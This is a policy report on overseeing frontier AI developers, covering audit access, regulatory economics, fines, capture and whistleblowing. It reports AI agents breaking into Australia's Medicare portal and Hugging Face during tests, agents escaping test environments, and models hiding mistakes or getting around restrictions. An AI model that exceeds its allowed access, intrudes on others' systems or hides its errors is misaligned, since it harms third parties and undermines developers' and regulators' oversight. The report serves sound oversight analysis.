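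*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to see more than a model's answers. Most audits of leading models at the time relied on "black-box" access, in which the auditor can only send the model questions and read its replies. "White-box" access includes the model's weights and internal calculations, so the auditor can attack it more effectively, study how it reaches its answers and train it further. The paper also calls for auditors to see the developer's code, training data, methods and internal test results.

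A practising auditor disagreed in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), complaining that academics had written the paper about work that mostly happens outside academia. Both views may be right about different audits. An auditor can tell from the outputs alone whether a recruitment program rejects more women than men. But a model that refuses to help an auditor with a cyberattack might help if asked differently, and someone with access to the weights could remove the refusals.

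Ritchie and colleagues report that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised Britain's AISI for working as quickly as a start-up. By his account, AISI starts large-scale tests as soon as Anthropic provides the model, so Anthropic decides when testing can begin, however fast AISI's staff work.

### The Australian disclosure

A 2026 break-in at an Australian government website shows how long an incident can stay hidden. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the break-in from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

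On 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI was running an internal AI agent without the safeguards it usually applies to its public models. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI and the government have found no evidence that it reached patients' records.

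OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company began that review partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. Without the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI might have found the Medicare intrusion much later or not at all.

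On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Perhaps nobody, though OpenAI had the records |
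| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI and, from 11 September, Services Australia |

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. OpenAI was responsible for the 29 days and for choosing a public inbox. But the Australian government took the last nine days to pass the news on, and it could have noticed the intrusion on its own server in June. Realtid's Swedish article *AI tog hackade myndighet*, citing the American broadcaster NPR, reports that an official inquiry will examine why the country's security agencies missed the intrusion.

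A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If California's 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email. But that report would have gone to California, and the intrusion may not have been serious enough to count under the state's law. If OpenAI had not noticed the incident during the first 54 days, shortening that period would have required a duty to search its records sooner.

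This incident left traces on somebody else's computer, but when a model misbehaves entirely within a developer's own systems, no victim can report it. Realtid reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its models had hidden mistakes or got around restrictions. Outsiders can't tell whether those are nearly all such cases or a tiny fraction.

### Hidden facts and hidden actions

Economists studied regulators' ignorance long before modern AI, mostly in industries such as electricity and telephones. *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) distinguishes two problems. With hidden information, the company knows something the regulator doesn't, such as how much it costs to supply a customer. With hidden action, the regulator cannot see what the company does, such as how hard its managers work to reduce costs. For a frontier developer,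 a model's dangerous abilities are hidden information, and the care its staff take in looking for them is a hidden action.

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, worked out how a regulator should treat a monopoly when it must rely on the company's own report of its costs. Suppose a water company can supply each unit for either $4 or $6, and only the company knows which. Customers buy 60 million units if the price is $4 and 40 million if it is $6. If the regulator sets the price equal to whatever cost the company reports, a company with a cost of $4 will report $6. It then makes:

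($6 − $4) × 40 million = $80 million

That $80 million is an information rent, the extra gain a company keeps because the regulator cannot verify its costs.

The regulator can reduce the rent by making the false report less profitable. It offers the company two options. A company that reports the low cost charges $4 and also receives a payment large enough to make honesty worthwhile. A company that reports the high cost must charge more than $6, so it sells less, and the regulator takes the extra profit. In Armstrong and Sappington's simplified version of the model, the best price for a company that reports the high cost is:

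price = high cost + [φ ÷ (1 − φ)] × (1 − α) × (high cost − low cost)

Here φ is the probability that the company's cost is low, and α is how much the regulator values a dollar of company profit compared with a dollar for customers. If both are one half, the price is $6 + (1 × 0.5 × $2) = $7. Customers buy 30 million units at that price, so the rent falls from $80 million to $60 million (30 million × $2).

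The regulator still has to pay a low-cost company $60 million to tell the truth. If the company's cost really is $6, customers pay $1 too much and buy 10 million fewer units than they should. In either case, the public loses because the regulator doesn't know the company's cost, and none of that loss appears in the regulator's budget.

AI regulators do not set prices or pay subsidies, so these formulas do not apply to them directly. But officials may base their requirements partly on what developers say they can manage. If a developer claims that a $10 million safety test would cost $30 million, officials may drop the test as too expensive, saving the developer $10 million but leaving the public without the test.

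Armstrong and Sappington describe companies that sometimes have no reason to lie to a regulator about their costs, because overstating one means understating another. Developers may face a similar conflict over how capable their models are, because a developer that told officials its model was too weak to be dangerous would disappoint customers and investors. Developers' claims about what their models can do may therefore be more reliable than their claims about what safety work costs.

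### Rewarding effort nobody can see

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added hidden action to the problem in 1986. In their model, the regulator can see what a company ends up spending but can't tell whether high spending is due to a hard job or careless managers. *Jean Tirole* (2014), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences published when Tirole won the Nobel prize in economics, explains the trade-off. If the government repays everything the company spends, managers gain nothing by saving money. A fixed price lets them keep every dollar they save, but it has to be high enough for an inefficient company to accept, so an efficient company makes a large profit.

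Laffont and Tirole's solution is to let the company choose from a menu of contracts. A company that expects low costs picks a fixed price, and one that expects higher costs shares any overrun with the government. Under certain assumptions, a menu of only two contracts, full repayment and a fixed price, achieves at least three-quarters of the benefit of the best possible scheme.

A fixed price can also lead a company to cut quality, because the company keeps what it saves. The danger is greater when buyers cannot judge quality until they have used the product. If quality also matters a lot, the regulator should reward cost-cutting less.

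A developer hurrying to launch a model gains from every week it cuts from safety testing, and neither its customers nor the regulator can easily see what it skipped. A rule that only requires a report doesn't remove this incentive, because a company can report fully on tests it rushed.

Regulators also deal with the same companies year after year, which can discourage those companies from being honest. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* describes the "ratchet effect", in which a company that admits its costs are low can expect stricter demands later. A developer that could complete a required test in two weeks might have a reason to work slowly if it worries that officials will expect the same speed on every later test.

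### When does it pay to break the rule?

The following inspection example shows what hidden action can mean for a regulator. A developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and can save $250 million by skipping a duty, the amount a two-week launch delay might cost. The most that the EU can fine it is 3 percent of revenue, or $600 million. On purely financial grounds, it complies only if:

chance of paying the full fine × $600 million > $250 million

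The chance of the maximum fine therefore has to exceed $250 million ÷ $600 million, or about 42 percent. That chance depends on how likely officials are to discover the breach and then prove it. If they discover 60 percent of breaches and win the maximum fine in 70 percent of those cases, the overall chance is just 42 percent.

| Situation | Cost to the company if caught | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|
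| Maximum fine | $600 million | 42% |
| Half the maximum | $300 million | 83% |
| A quarter of the maximum | $150 million | Even certain detection is not enough |
| Maximum fine two years later, if the company can earn 10% a year on the money | $496 million | 50% |
| Maximum fine for a company with revenue of $65 billion | $1.95 billion | 13% |
| Maximum fine and a month off the EU market | $933 million | 27% |

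The last row assumes that a fifth of the company's revenue comes from the EU. A month's absence then costs it another $333 million.

Paperwork rules are fairly easy to enforce because complying with them is cheap. A company that could save $5 million by skipping its documentation would have a financial reason to comply even if the chance of the full fine were just 1 percent. Rules that might delay a launch are much harder to enforce. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not deter a company that could save $250 million by breaking the rules, even if it were certain to be caught, unless the courts counted more than 250 violations.

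A government could raise fines instead of hiring more inspectors. But if the chance of the full penalty were only 10 percent, the fine would have to exceed $2.5 billion. That is 12.5 percent of this company's revenue, more than four times the EU's limit.

The example leaves out several reasons to obey the law. A scandal could cost the company customers and staff, and victims could sue if the skipped work led to harm. An employee might report the breach. If the AI Office withdrew the model from the market, the company could lose more than the fine and might still have to do the work it had skipped. Many managers also obey laws without calculating the odds. But the maximum fine is rare in most areas of law, and a company in a close race may value an early launch at more than $250 million.

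The calculation also assumes that the regulator controls the chance of detection. If officials learn of breaches mainly from the companies' own reports, each company largely sets its own chance of being caught. Heavy fines may then discourage it from looking for problems. OpenAI discovered the Australian intrusion by searching its own records, and a company that expected a $600 million fine for whatever it found might search less thoroughly.

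### Judging companies by their peers

A regulator that cannot verify one company's claims can compare it with similar companies. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed basing the price each company receives on the costs of others like it. A company then gains nothing by exaggerating its own costs and keeps whatever it saves by reducing them. Shleifer noted that the American Medicare programme already paid hospitals in much this way, with the amount depending on the patient's diagnosis. Regulators have also used the method for British water and sewerage companies, as Dijkstra, an economist at the University of Groningen, notes.

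An AI regulator could compare developers' test results, incidents and staffing in the same way. If six developers found that their models could help with a certain kind of cyberattack and a seventh reported nothing, officials would know to question the seventh. Rivals may also know things about a company that the regulator does not. For example, an engineer at one laboratory can judge whether another laboratory's claim that a test takes three months is plausible.

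Comparing companies' reports is less reliable when there are only a few companies. Suppose a regulator asks every developer what a test costs and allows each one the average of what the others report. If two developers agree to overstate the cost by $10 million each, their allowances rise by $500,000 each when there are 21 developers, but by $5 million each when there are three. In *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, Chong and Huet (2006) studied repeated dealings between a regulator and two identical companies, and found that collusion is harder to sustain if the regulator rewards a company that tells the truth when the other does not.

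Frontier developers also differ in their businesses. Google has a huge advertising business, Meta has published the weights of some of its models, and Anthropic sells access to models it keeps on servers it controls. An unusual figure from one company may reflect its business rather than carelessness. Shleifer's method can adjust for differences the regulator can observe, but with seven companies there may be almost nothing left to compare after those adjustments.

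*A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition* (Sobel, 1999) adds that the method may discourage useful investment. For AI, a more serious weakness is that all the developers may neglect the same danger, in which case comparing their results would not reveal it to the regulator.

Having few companies does let a regulator know each one better. In the staffing example above, five supervisors follow each developer full time. They could learn how its teams work, remember what it promised last year and notice when a familiar test disappears from a report. A regulator with hundreds of companies could not give each one that much attention. It is uncertain whether this closer knowledge makes up for having fewer companies to compare, but JPMorgan Chase's losses in 2012 show that even 65 examiners at one bank can miss what it does not report.

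### Dependence and capture

Supervisors who know a company well may also come to see things its way. The economist George Stigler published the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. According to *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, he thought governments regulate mainly to promote private interests, not the general welfare. Shleifer has since defended a more favourable theory, that the growth of regulation in the 20th century was an efficient way to control business.

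*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All of this is true of frontier AI. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise ask people who have it, many of whom work for the companies.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats capture by AI companies as less of a concern. It accepts that capture can happen without corruption but argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. Many other groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, could also try to influence an AI regulator because AI threatens their incomes.

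*How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as an industry taking over regulation so that the regulation puts private welfare before public welfare. Wei and colleagues consider companies' participation in policymaking important and do not treat it as capture in itself. Their evidence comes from 17 interviews in which experts described how companies might gain influence, such as by influencing the media, which came up in seven interviews.

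*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines news articles published around large international AI events. It identifies 27 patterns of corporate influence and compares the companies' methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are good evidence of what companies try to do, but weaker evidence that those efforts changed officials' decisions.

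*Reverse regulatory capture* points out that businesses sometimes warn of capture to defeat a rule they dislike. For example, a developer that mainly wants to avoid needing a licence could argue that a licensing law would only protect its larger rivals.

The government testing bodies AISI and CAISI depend on developers for permission to test unreleased models, and some of their senior specialists came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People also leave government to work for the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI's first director under its earlier name, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft that year and said he would give his fees to charity. Jobs like these add to the risk that officials will avoid angering a possible employer.

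Britain has also accepted help in kind from OpenAI and Anthropic, which will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models in a government biosecurity programme, Eastern Eye reports. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a 'world first'* gives the same figure without "up to". The government is putting in £100 million for a new laboratory and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, so the companies could supply as much as 55 percent of the combined £365 million.

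The credits probably cost the companies less than £200 million. If the companies value the credits at their normal prices, and computing costs half that much, the true cost is about £100 million. Britain benefits because researchers get powerful tools that the government would otherwise have to buy or do without. But the researchers may build their work around two companies' models and find it hard to switch later. The £200 million maximum is also more than three times AISI's planned yearly budget of £60 million, and AISI tests both companies' models.

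The credits go to biosecurity research, not to AISI, and accepting them does not prove capture. That would require evidence that officials changed a decision because of the companies and that the public was worse off as a result. For example, AISI might delay a damaging report on a model while ministers negotiated more credits. No such case has come to light. The vulnerabilities that AISI found in both companies' models became known before the government announced the credits in October 2026, so it is too early to know whether the credits will affect its work.

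Officials may not have been captured even when they change a decision after a company asks them to. California's legislators removed the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047 after Anthropic requested it. That is clear evidence of influence, but the legislators may also have agreed that the state did not need another regulator.

The British government's delay in regulating frontier developers is similarly hard to interpret. In opposition, Peter Kyle called for binding rules on companies developing powerful AI. As technology secretary, he noted that some spent more on innovation than the British state and recommended "a sense of humility" in dealing with them. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing investment, especially from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. If so, the companies' economic importance changed the policy while Britain still had no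 frontier AI regulator for them to capture.

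## What does independent checking cost, and does it work?

Checking a frontier developer's claims independently would probably cost a few million dollars a year, a tiny part of what the developer spends on one model. It is harder to find people than money, because only a few hundred specialists do this work. In other industries, checks have worked best when the checker had inside access to the company and did not depend on it. Most arrangements planned for AI meet only one of those conditions.

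The costs below are for one of seven developers. They come from the staffing and state-law examples above and from new examples in this section.

| Check | What it reveals | Who pays | Yearly cost per developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory powers | Documents and, if officials insist, the model itself | Taxpayers, in the EU | $5.4 million for a full regulator | Officials must know what to ask for |
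| Third-party audit | Whether the company does what it promised | The developer | $0.8 million to $5 million | The company chooses and pays its auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Daily work, including on unreleased models | Probably the developer | About $4.2 million | The company can end the arrangement |
| Whistleblowers and incident reports | Problems that somebody has noticed | Mostly the developer | About $1.8 million | Many problems never reach the regulator |

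### How Boeing checked its own aircraft

The best-known case of a government saving money by relying on a company is aircraft approval in the US. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but it lets manufacturers do much of the checking. Boeing paid about 1,500 employees in a unit that checked designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

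Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work it delegated to manufacturers. That is $180,000 per employee, so he presumably meant $1.8 billion a year.

By then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. Several official inquiries examined how the FAA had come to approve it:

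- The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by an international team of aviation regulators, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it.
- The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without sending the FAA certification documents that detailed the change. Key FAA engineers said they had not known about it.
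- The House transportation committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, with results he called catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA at Boeing knew this and did not tell the agency.

The House committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of these representatives reported feeling undue pressure. Hiring more FAA engineers might not have been enough, because the committee found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts.

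In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the crisis would cost it $18.6 billion, about ten times the $1.8 billion a year that Elwell mentioned. But FAA staff might have missed the fault too, and American airlines had very few fatal accidents under the same system in the decade before the crashes. When Congress reformed the system in 2020, it kept delegation but required the FAA itself to approve the company's representatives and banned managers from interfering with their work.

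*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the case that letting companies certify themselves creates dangerous conflicts of interest. It also argues that auditors must examine the technical evidence and not just accept a company's statements. The paper's lead author works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which was set up to develop this kind of auditing.

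The FAA had two advantages that AI regulators lack. Boeing could not sell an aircraft without the FAA's approval, and engineers had decades of experience with how aircraft fail.

### Europe's compulsory powers

Three articles of the AI Act give the European Commission the strongest legal powers to check frontier developers. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. Article 93 lets the Commission order a company to obey the law, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Officials can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to Fortune.

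Sending a request for information costs the government little, but an evaluation costs more. Five people working on one for three months would cost about $445,000, at AISI's average of $356,000 per person a year. Using as much computing as OpenAI used to attack its own system before releasing GPT-5.6 would add $1.75 million, bringing the total to about $2.2 million. The AI Office's €9.08 million tender for outside technical help would pay for four or five such evaluations.

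The office sent its first requests in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release.

In October the Commission's Henna Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information. The AI Office had found that the documents they volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. After the companies replied, the office sent both further questions on 6 November about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

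In November, almost four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the office was still asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. In those cases, a company may have no record to hand over, even under a legal demand.

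The AI Office has not publicly used its stronger powers against a frontier developer. ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz* reports that proceedings usually take months or years and that Brussels is not currently discussing a ban on any model. It also cites an EU official who said Europe's dependence on the United States affects enforcement. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares.

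Foreign governments can also block access, and fining a company for refusing access does little if American law forbids the company to give it. In spring 2026, Britain's AISI was the only European public body to have tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, The Decoder reported. The EU then waited months to test Mythos because of American export controls. An EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express.

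### Does the AI Act cover tests before release?

The New York Times reported on 27 September 2026 that it is unclear how the AI Act applies to testing before release. This matters because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked other organisations during tests.

The wording of the Act supports both sides. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it.

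Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission disagrees, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, says it can act from the testing phase onwards if a company loses control of a model and this affects the EU market. Another official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing itself, but would once a model got out and affected the market, as in the Hugging Face attack (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

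Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, and a court may have to decide. Even if the Commission wins, its powers over an unreleased model would begin only after a test had gone wrong. It could punish a company for a badly secured test, which would encourage others to be careful, but it could not routinely inspect tests beforehand.

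### Compulsory and voluntary audits

An auditor can examine a company's practices before anything goes wrong. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Starting in 2028, the Illinois law, SB 315, requires yearly audits of developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds as in California's law.

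The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. The company can make them read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to copy it. Auditors must report whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, explain any important failures and assess its internal controls.

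The audit tests whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. The public sees a version of the report with trade secrets and security details removed, and the law entitles the state's attorney general only to a redacted copy. An official who doubts the auditor's conclusion may therefore be unable to check the evidence.

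California has considered two other approaches. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify developers that volunteered. Certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits, giving them a reason to pay for an audit. But the certifying bodies would have competed for customers, and the easiest way to attract a developer is to require less of it. AB 1405, the proposal to enrol AI auditors with the state, would also have given people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

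The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, includes an outside auditor, internal controls and a board committee. AP described it as an agreement to "self-police". It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own only if the federal rules require equivalent audits and appear in a law, regulation or guidance document, so the accord probably would not qualify.

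### What would an audit cost?

AI evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, so little is known about their fees. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit and how long each takes, but do not estimate prices. The lowest level lasts a few weeks to a few months and focuses on one AI system. The next takes months, covers the company's practices more broadly and includes interviews with staff. The third lasts several years and gives the auditor full access to the company's models. The highest uses continuous checks designed to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive the auditor.

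The example below estimates the cost of the first three levels. It assumes that each auditor costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, and that for every three auditors, one of the developer's technical staff works with them full time, at a cost of $1 million a year. The team sizes are also assumptions.

| Level | Audit team | Auditors' fee | Developer's staff time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
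| 1 | 6 people for two months | $0.5 million | $0.3 million | $0.8 million |
| 2 | 12 people for six months | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| 3 | 20 people all year | $10 million | $6.7 million | $16.7 million |

Even the third level costs less than 2 percent of a $1 billion training run. But Brundage and colleagues do not think anyone can yet carry out the third or fourth level. Auditors lack some of the necessary methods, such as secure ways to verify how a company uses all its computing power. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models was among the first audits to reach even the lowest level.

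The two lower levels of audit, the only ones a government can require today, can find honest mistakes but are unlikely to catch deliberate deception.

The Illinois penalties are also low compared with the cost of an audit. A developer that fails to hire an auditor can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. If a thorough audit costs $5 million, skipping it saves at least $4 million in the first year and $2 million in each later year. Bad publicity would probably deter a well-known company from skipping the audit, but the cheapest way to avoid both the publicity and the fine would be to buy a $0.8 million audit.

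### When a company pays its own auditor

An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason not to upset it. The Illinois law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor whose only clients were three developers, each paying $3 million, would lose a third of its income if one left.

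This problem can become serious, as it did in accountancy. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. It approved Enron's accounts, and Enron collapsed the following year.

There is also good experimental evidence that independent checking can work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers worked with the state's regulator to change this system for some factories but not others. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that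 a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

A similar system for AI would cost little extra. If seven developers each paid $3 million into a pool, a regulator would have $21 million to pay the auditors it assigned, and could spend a little more on repeating some of their tests. Brundage and colleagues list such a pool among several options, along with payment by insurers, but recommend more research before choosing one. The Gujarat result may not fully apply to AI, because a second inspector can measure a factory's smoke again, while AI auditors do not yet agree on what to measure.

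### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer, with continuing access to its models and staff. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. These promises are too recent to have a track record.

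Under the same cost assumptions as the audit example, a permanent team of five would cost $2.5 million a year and take up $1.7 million worth of the developer's staff time. The team could see training runs, failed tests and the developer's internal use of its models, which a yearly visitor might miss.

The Australian Medicare break-in shows what such a team might add. An embedded evaluator who followed the security team's work could have known about the break-in 29 days before OpenAI told the Australian government. In the 54 days before the evaluator could have learned of it this way, the evaluator could have helped only by searching the company's records independently.

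The evaluators' contract would also have to let them report to someone outside the company. If they can report only to its managers or board, the government learns nothing new. And because the commitments are voluntary, a developer could end the arrangement after an unwelcome report.

Resident bank examiners are the closest precedent, but they work for the government and banks cannot dismiss them. Examiners still missed the losses at JPMorgan Chase. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described staff who deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up.

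One remedy is to move evaluators between companies regularly, as the American nuclear regulator does with its inspectors. If each evaluator moves every two years and needs three months to learn how the new company works, a team of five loses about an eighth of its working time, worth about $300,000 a year. That is a small cost for the protection, though developers may object to an evaluator who has just spent two years learning a rival's secrets.

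### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Employees can tell a regulator things it might not think to ask about. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found in *Occupational Fraud 2024* that tips had uncovered 43 percent of the workplace frauds it studied, and external audits only 3 percent. Auditors mostly check accounts and don't search for every kind of fraud, so the comparison is a little unfair to them, but it suggests that a cheap tip line can find things an expensive audit misses.

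The $1.8 million a year in the table above combines a seventh of the cost of California's ten posts with the cost of a developer's own incident and complaint staff in the SB 53 example. Much of it pays for people to be available in case something happens.

The AI Office has launched an online tool for whistleblowers. Illinois bans retaliation against employees who report a serious danger or a breach of its law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel. But its special protections cover only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. Other employees would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

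Staff at frontier developers also have a lot to lose by speaking out. In 2024 OpenAI was criticized for exit agreements under which former employees could lose their shares if they spoke badly of the company, and it then dropped those terms. A law can protect an employee's job, but it does less for someone who fears that no other laboratory will hire them.

Companies' own incident reports arrive more regularly, if the law defines an incident broadly enough. The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes officials as saying that both companies told the Commission about their summer incidents before making them public. Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but most of the state's definition requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. An agent that broke into a government website without damaging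 anything would probably not count, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

Illinois also requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. Officials will receive these summaries even if there has been no accident, but the companies still write them.

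### A few hundred specialists

All these checks except incident reporting need people who can test frontier models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people focused on frontier AI. More than 100 of them work at Britain's AISI. METR has 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, has 15 to 20.

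Suppose there are 300 in total, and 200 of them work outside AISI. Auditing seven developers once a year would take:

| Level | Auditors needed over a year | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4% |
| 2 | 42 | 21% |
| 3 | 140 | 70% |

Embedded teams of five at each developer would take another 35 people. The regulator in the staffing example would need 81 staff, not counting its lawyers. With second-level audits added, the three forms of checking would need 158 people. That is more than half of all 300 specialists, and it doesn't include anyone who continued to do research.

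Even fewer of these organisations can do any one task, because most specialise. SecureBio, for example, tests for biological risks. An audit covering biology, cybersecurity and deception might need several organisations, and seven developers might want the same biology team in the same month. Ordinary computer security is an exception, because many firms already audit it. A developer can easily find someone to check its passwords and networks, but not its defences against the theft of model weights.

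In such a small market, one contractor may work for several rival developers. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, was involved in test incidents at both Meta and Google in 2026. A mistake in one evaluator's methods could therefore affect several companies. Evaluators also depend on developers for access to the next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this may discourage evaluators from publishing harsh findings.

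More money would increase the supply of evaluators, but slowly, because new ones have to learn how frontier models work, and the best place to learn is inside a developer. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors could probably cover most developers at the lower levels by recruiting from neighbouring fields. If governments made thorough audits compulsory before there were enough qualified auditors, developers would either wait for one or hire a bad one. In the earlier example, delay cost a developer $18 million a day, so waiting two weeks for an auditor would cost about 50 times as much as the $5 million audit.
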